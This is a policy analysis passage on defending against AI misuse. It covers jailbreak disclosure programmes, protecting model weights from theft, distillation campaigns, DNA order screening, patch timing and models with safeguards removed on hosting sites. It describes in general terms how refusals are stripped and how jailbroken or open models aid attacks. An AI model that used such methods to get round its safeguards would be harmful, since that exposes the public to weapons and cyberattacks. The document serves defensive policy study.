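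Researchers also take a legal risk, because trying to get harmful answers from a model breaks the developers' usage policies. Companies often promise not to take legal action against people who report security flaws in good faith, but that promise may not cover jailbreaks. The law may also discourage companies from replying to reports, since a record of the report could help someone sue them for negligence.

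Anthropic set up a more open programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 after the US government reportedly suspended access to the model within days of its launch because of an alleged jailbreak. Anyone can submit a finding without signing a secrecy agreement, report it to other developers and publish it once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. The programme pays nothing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that Anthropic is more open about cyber jailbreaks than about weapons because of outside pressure, more than the severity of the risk. But a developer also has good reason to be more secretive about biological jailbreaks, at least until it has fixed them.

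They propose that secrecy agreements should cover full prompts and harmful answers, but let researchers describe their findings in general terms after a fix or a set period. Researchers should also be free to warn governments and other affected developers. Developers would publish their grading criteria and, ideally, let an independent expert hear appeals. Later, an independent organisation modelled on CERT/CC would handle reports for the whole industry. In July 2026, researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws to CERT/CC, but the tool depends on developers' cooperation.

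The comparison with software is limited because variations of a jailbreak may survive a repair. Publishing the full method could therefore help attackers even after a long delay. A general description is safer, but outsiders cannot use it to check whether the repair worked.

### Protecting the weights from theft

None of these safeguards or repairs works on a stolen copy of the model, because the thief runs it on other computers. Theft is much like an open-weight release, except that the developer did not choose it and may not know about it.

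RAND, a US research organisation, interviewed 32 experts for *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) and identified 38 ways to steal a model's weights. The report defines five security levels according to which attackers each level should be able to stop. The measures in the table are examples, and each level also includes the measures from those below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of added measures |
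|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers making untargeted attacks | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort or untargeted attacks | Weights stored only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, well-resourced terrorists and insiders | Interfaces that make copying harder, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Leading state-sponsored groups in most of their standard operations | Hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers |
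| SL5 | The most capable states in most of their top-priority operations | Weights stored on an isolated network except in production, eight independent layers |

Model weights that are well protected against one kind of theft can still be stolen in another way. For example, a company can encrypt its main copy of the weights and still lose them through a forgotten second copy or a bribed employee.

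The size of the weights helps the defender because it makes them slow to copy out. Suppose they fill 2 terabytes, and the example service sends out 10 million answers a day of about 2 kilobytes each, or 20 gigabytes in total. If hardware limits outgoing data to that amount, a thief would need at least 100 days to copy the weights. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits extremely useful, while others thought they would be ineffective and would severely disrupt legitimate work.

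RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. Developers do not publish their exact levels, as the talk *Security* points out, so outsiders have to estimate them. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an analysis from 2026, puts the leading companies at roughly SL3, which would protect them against criminals and insiders but not states, although Anthropic had adopted some measures closer to SL4. Anthropic described the security standard it introduced in 2025 as suitable against sophisticated attackers other than states.

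Recent lapses suggest that even this estimate may be too optimistic. In April 2026, unauthorised users reportedly reached Claude Mythos Preview through a contractor's access on the day Anthropic launched it for selected defenders. Anthropic had also accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code. Better-equipped attackers might exploit such mistakes, though neither incident involved stolen weights. The most dangerous copies of a model may be those the public never uses, such as research versions without safety training. *Closing the AI Security Gap* recommends protecting these more strongly than the public model.

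Anthropic has since delayed the next model's main training by at least six weeks, partly to improve the security of its weights. It also moved more than 100 technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, according to Rojas's *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (2026). Securing the weights will not protect every valuable secret, because a person can share some methods for building better models in a brief conversation, as RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) warns.

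### Distillation

A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities without stealing its weights or anything else from the developer's computers. In *distillation*, the rival sends the stronger model many prompts and trains its own model on the answers. The rival can leave the original's safeguards out of the new model.

On 8 September 2026 the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai) of doing this on an industrial scale. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the agencies described false accounts and resellers that removed identifying information from requests. The agencies said the campaigns had run since late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a weaker claim than government direction. China rejected the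 accusations (Associated Press, 2026).

An earlier White House memo, quoted in ASIS's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*, said that such campaigns used tens of thousands of proxy accounts. Suppose a company collects 5 million answers over 180 days through 20,000 accounts. Each account would average only 1.4 requests a day, fewer than many ordinary customers. To detect the campaign, the developer would have to notice what the accounts have in common.

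The agencies suggested subtly altering the answers sent to suspected distillers without telling them. This could spoil the distiller's training data without revealing that the developer had noticed. The Next Web objects that a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers and have no way of knowing. That could be dangerous if the customer relied on them for medical or engineering work. Refusing the request openly would be safer for honest customers, but it would alert a distiller, who could then switch accounts.

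People also disagree about how much distillation matters. The agencies called it "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. Just Security quoted Dmitri Alperovitch, co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, making the more modest claim that it partly explains the rapid progress of Chinese models. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up as developers get better at detecting and limiting distillation (Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026)). American technology companies are also divided, according to Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026).

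Counting the copied answers cannot show how much they improved a rival's model. A better test would be to train the same model with and without them, but only the accused companies could do this for their own models. The risk of misuse also depends on which abilities a rival copies. If a model refuses to explain how to build a biological weapon, its refusals give the rival no instructions to learn from. Programming skill is harder to withhold because the developer sells it to everyone, and attackers can use it too. Z.ai, for example, publishes the weights of its GLM models, so any cyber skills they gain through distillation also become available to people no developer can monitor.

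## Defences outside the model

Some attackers will have a capable model that never refuses, whatever the leading developers do. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* points out that safeguards are not mandatory and can fail. But getting an answer from a model is only one step towards causing harm, and the later steps often require things a model cannot supply.

In the worked threat model, a low-skilled person coached by an unprotected assistant had a 1 in 400 chance of success, assuming a 10 per cent chance of getting the materials. If controls on materials cut the chance of getting them to 2 per cent, the overall chance of success falls to 1 in 2,000. The controls work equally well whether the plan came from a jailbroken chatbot, a stolen model or a library.

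In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan list the biological steps where governments could intervene now: buying materials, accessing specialised equipment, and applying skills learned only through practice. In cybersecurity, an attacker with working code still has to find a victim who has not installed the fix.

### Screening orders for DNA

Scientists can order a gene by sending its sequence to a company, which builds the DNA and ships it. Some laboratories print their own DNA with a benchtop synthesizer. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces concern about misuse to 2002, when researchers made poliovirus chemically. By the mid-2000s, private groups had written screening software that companies could use voluntarily.

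On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a stricter policy for federally funded research. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, anyone who receives federal money for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and synthesizers only from certified suppliers. A certified supplier handles an order as follows:

1. It verifies who the customer is.
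2. It runs every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code, through screening software that NIST has tested. The software looks for sequences linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins.
3. If the software flags the order, its operator reports this to federal authorities such as the FBI. The supplier also reports any concern it cannot resolve.
4. The supplier keeps records for at least eight years.

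New synthesizers may run only jobs that approved software has authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and remain ineligible for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. NIST will red-team the suppliers and their software, whereas suppliers previously vouched for themselves. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

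Its most serious gap is that privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from any supplier. A supplier that sells only to them has little reason to pay for screening. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, relays other criticisms from *Science*. Kevin Esvelt of MIT worries that people could split an order into pieces below the 50-nucleotide limit. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes that the policy applies only in the United States and does not cover synthesizers already in use, although it encourages manufacturers to buy them back. Researchers can also modify existing DNA without ordering a new sequence, so screening cannot block every route to a dangerous pathogen.

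AI creates a further problem for software that compares orders with a list of known dangers, because a protein-design model can change a toxin's sequence so that it no longer closely resembles the listed one. In *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, CSIS expects list-based screening to miss AI-generated agents over time. The most recent test, which Horvitz (2026) reports in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, is more encouraging. It covered four tools whose makers had recently patched them against such redesigns. Two reliably detected redesigned fragments as short as 50 nucleotides, and upgrades improved the other two. But the test used variants of proteins already known to be dangerous, so it does not rule out CSIS's prediction about agents with no close known relative.

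NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes a Google DeepMind prototype that watermarks AI-designed proteins without impairing their function. A watermark could help a supplier trace a design to a model with safeguards. A missing watermark would reveal little, because an attacker could use a model that doesn't add one.

### How much screening is enough

Attackers look for the weakest supplier, so average screening performance can be as misleading as average tamper resistance. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the 2030 goals of Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity organisation. The goals are for more than 80 per cent of companies selling synthetic DNA or benchtop devices to screen both orders and customers, and for 90 per cent of providers to catch dangerous sequences in realistic red-team tests.

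Suppose that 80 per cent of suppliers screen orders and that 90 per cent of those catch a given dangerous order. Then 72 per cent of all suppliers (0.8 × 0.9) would stop it. A buyer who chose a supplier at random would fail 72 per cent of the time and might be reported to the police, but one who knew which suppliers were in the other 28 per cent would succeed every time.

Monrad and colleagues therefore want policies that leave attackers unsure which suppliers would let an order through. This conflicts somewhat with the US policy, because researchers must know which suppliers the government has certified, and an attacker with the same information can try ordering from the rest. Requiring every supplier to screen would largely remove the conflict.

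The industry seems ready for such a law. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) presents an open letter signed by the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, along with leaders of American companies that make synthetic DNA. AI companies have an interest in sharing the burden of prevention with another industry. The DNA makers would bear the cost, but a universal rule would stop less careful competitors from undercutting them.

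Bills in both houses of Congress would extend screening beyond federal grantees. NTI wants lawmakers to combine them and cover every provider, reseller and synthesizer manufacturer that sells to US or foreign customers. The European Commission has also included screening in its biotechnology bill, according to ARI (2026), a US advocacy group. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that access to the American market could persuade foreign suppliers to screen without a treaty. That incentive would not affect a supplier with no American customers.

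### Fixing software before attackers can exploit it

Cybersecurity defenders can use the same AI capability as attackers, so an AI developer can help defenders by giving them a model before attackers get it. Defenders use the model to search their software for flaws, and the software's maintainers then write fixes, test them and release an update. But each user remains vulnerable until the update is installed.

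Through Anthropic's Project Glasswing, defenders used Claude Mythos Preview to find 10,000 or more vulnerabilities, each of which someone needed to check and repair. At a hypothetical rate of 100 repairs a week across all maintainers, 10,000 repairs would take nearly two years. Early access therefore helps most when developers also provide people, money or AI tools for the repairs.

Releasing a fix also reveals where the flaw was, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program. This problem long predates language models. In May 2017, the WannaCry worm disrupted British hospitals about two months after Microsoft released a fix for the flaw it used.

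AI shortens the time attackers need. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) cites Anthropic's September finding that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on known browser vulnerabilities in 12 per cent of attempts. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have a better than even chance of at least one success in six attempts. Some flaws are probably much harder to exploit than others, so repeated attempts on a hard one may all fail. But an attacker can choose an easy one, and Epoch AI estimates that each Firefox attack costs roughly $1,000, which suggests that cost would stop few criminal groups.

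In an invented example, 10,000 organisations use a program, and the number that have not installed a fix halves every *h* days. If a working attack appears *a* days after the fix, then:

total exposure = 10,000 × 2^(−*a*/*h*) × *h* ÷ 0.693

The result is in organisation-days, so ten organisations that each remain vulnerable for three days add 30.

| Time for half the remaining organisations to install the fix | Time until an attack appears | Exposure in organisation-days |
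|---|---|---|
| 20 days | 20 days | 144,000 |
| 20 days | 1 day | 279,000 |
| 10 days | 1 day | 135,000 |

An AI model that cuts the time to develop an attack from 20 days to one nearly doubles the time systems are exposed. Halving the time to install the fix more than offsets this increase. Automatic updates can make installation that much faster for browsers and phones, but a hospital may have to test an update on medical equipment first, and a power company may have to wait until it can safely shut a machine down.

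Kapoor and Narayanan are fairly optimistic about defenders. For years, automated tools that anyone could download have found software flaws faster than any human could, but defenders gained more from them because they had deeper access to the systems they were testing. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that earlier transitions were painful, when 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. They expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies to be at real risk this time, and call programmes like Glasswing important but insufficient. They propose AI-assisted red teaming for such organisations, and bug bounties that cover more than technology companies' products.

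### What model-hosting sites remove

Someone has to distribute an open-weight model before an attacker can run it. At this step, Hugging Face can hinder or help attackers more than any other platform because so many developers publish there. Stokel-Walker found that in July 2026 it hosted more than 6,500 models whose tags indicated that someone had removed their safeguards. Many were still available in November.

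The site's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. A model without refusals does not necessarily break this rule, because its maker may have designed it for something else. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing refusals, says it merely turns a model into "an answering machine". Researchers and penetration testers also have legitimate uses for such models. The count of 6,500 therefore does not measure violations or how capable the models are.

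In early October, Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive cyberattacks. But Stokel-Walker found other models on the site with similar descriptions, including one whose makers said they had tested it by generating ransomware. Hugging Face did not answer when asked why it had removed only the GLM-5.3 version.

Uploaders can easily evade a policy based on a model's stated purpose by changing the description without changing the weights. A hosting site could instead test the most capable uploads and require identification to download those that readily help with serious attacks. This would inconvenience some researchers, and copies would probably spread elsewhere.

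Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, acknowledges that determined criminals can remove safeguards themselves, but says that distributing ready-made models on a mass scale is different. Moderation would deprive attackers with little skill of a model that works as soon as it is downloaded, though it would do little to stop a group with its own technical staff.

### The case for resilience

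Kapoor and Narayanan define resilience as a system's capacity to withstand and adapt to harm. Faster patching, better hospitals and checks on dangerous materials all add to it. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had already argued that efforts to manage AI risks focused on changing how developers build and release models, and that society also needed to adapt.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call resilience the most neglected defence and say it must become central. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they do not think aligning models or restricting access can be enough. Restriction depends on a single barrier. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that nuclear non-proliferation efforts could at least control enriched uranium, whereas the basic techniques for building AI are well known. If a new method made training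 much cheaper, a society that had relied on restriction would suddenly face the danger unprepared.

They also worry that to keep such restrictions working, governments would have to control open-weight releases and then access to capable hosted models, and could end up deciding which AI research people may publish. As a warning, they cite the US government's attempts to restrict encryption, which later became the basis of secure online banking and commerce.

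Derek Thompson, the journalist Kapoor and Narayanan were replying to, thinks AI is different because it can develop abilities that even its developers didn't expect. A government can screen DNA orders because it already knows that synthetic DNA can be misused to cause harm, but it cannot prepare such a specific defence against a danger nobody has identified. General measures such as backups, spare hospital beds and emergency funds would still help, but they reduce the damage after an attack has started.

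For a contagious disease, that may be too late. An organisation can often restore its computers from backups, but nobody can undo deaths, and an infection keeps spreading while people develop a treatment. The first COVID-19 vaccines reached the public about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome, by which time more than a million people had died.

Suppose 100 people have a new disease and the number of cases doubles every ten days. There would be about 6,400 cases after 60 days and about 102,000 after 100 days. Better monitoring can greatly reduce the number of cases by allowing an earlier response, but only if hospitals and health agencies can act on the warning. The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) calls the US system "structurally incapable" of detecting and responding to some kinds of threat.

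This objection is strong against relying on recovery, but weaker against resilience as Kapoor and Narayanan define it, which includes DNA screening that acts before anyone becomes ill. But screening has to stop nearly every serious attempt, because a single release of a contagious pathogen could spread worldwide. Cyberattacks usually do more limited damage, although an attack on a hospital can also kill people. The case for keeping dangerous abilities out of public models is therefore much stronger in biology than in cybersecurity, even if governments invest heavily in resilience.

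### Using the time that restrictions buy

Supporters of restriction and supporters of resilience both see some value in delay. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan accept that slowing change can provide "valuable time". In the earlier essay, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that restrictions can delay wide access by a few months at most, and say governments should use those months to prepare. They also see some value in testing models before release if it gives defenders a head start.

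A closed model's lead of a few months over open models may be enough to protect some software. Suppose the lead is 180 days, defenders need 30 days to find a flaw and maintainers need 90 to release a fix. That leaves 60 days for installation. If the number of unprotected organisations halves every 20 days, one in eight will still be vulnerable when an equally capable open model arrives, compared with half if the number halves every 60 days. The lead therefore helps a browser maker much more than a hospital with old equipment, which needs help with installation as well as early access to the model.

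Biological defences take longer. The US screening policy takes 11 months to come into full force. Open-weight models are six to seven months behind closed ones in cybersecurity, and if the gap in biology is similar, an open model could match today's best closed models before October 2027. NTI's proposal for a wider law would give the Commerce Department a year to write the rules, so even if Congress passed it early in 2027, the rules might not be ready until early 2028.

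In the meantime, NIST has to test suppliers and approve screening software. Its duties under the policy depend on available funding, and Drew Endy of Stanford University doubts that the money is assured. Manufacturers would also need to replace or buy back the older synthesizers that the rule leaves out. Gronvall wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help against natural outbreaks too. Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026), in *Deterrence by Resilience*, add better disease monitoring and the ability to trace an attack to whoever carried it out.

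Most of this work will take longer than any one model's lead over open-weight models will last, so governments must begin before a dangerous model appears. Developers can gain time by restricting several generations of models in turn, but the strongest open-weight models will keep improving in the meantime.
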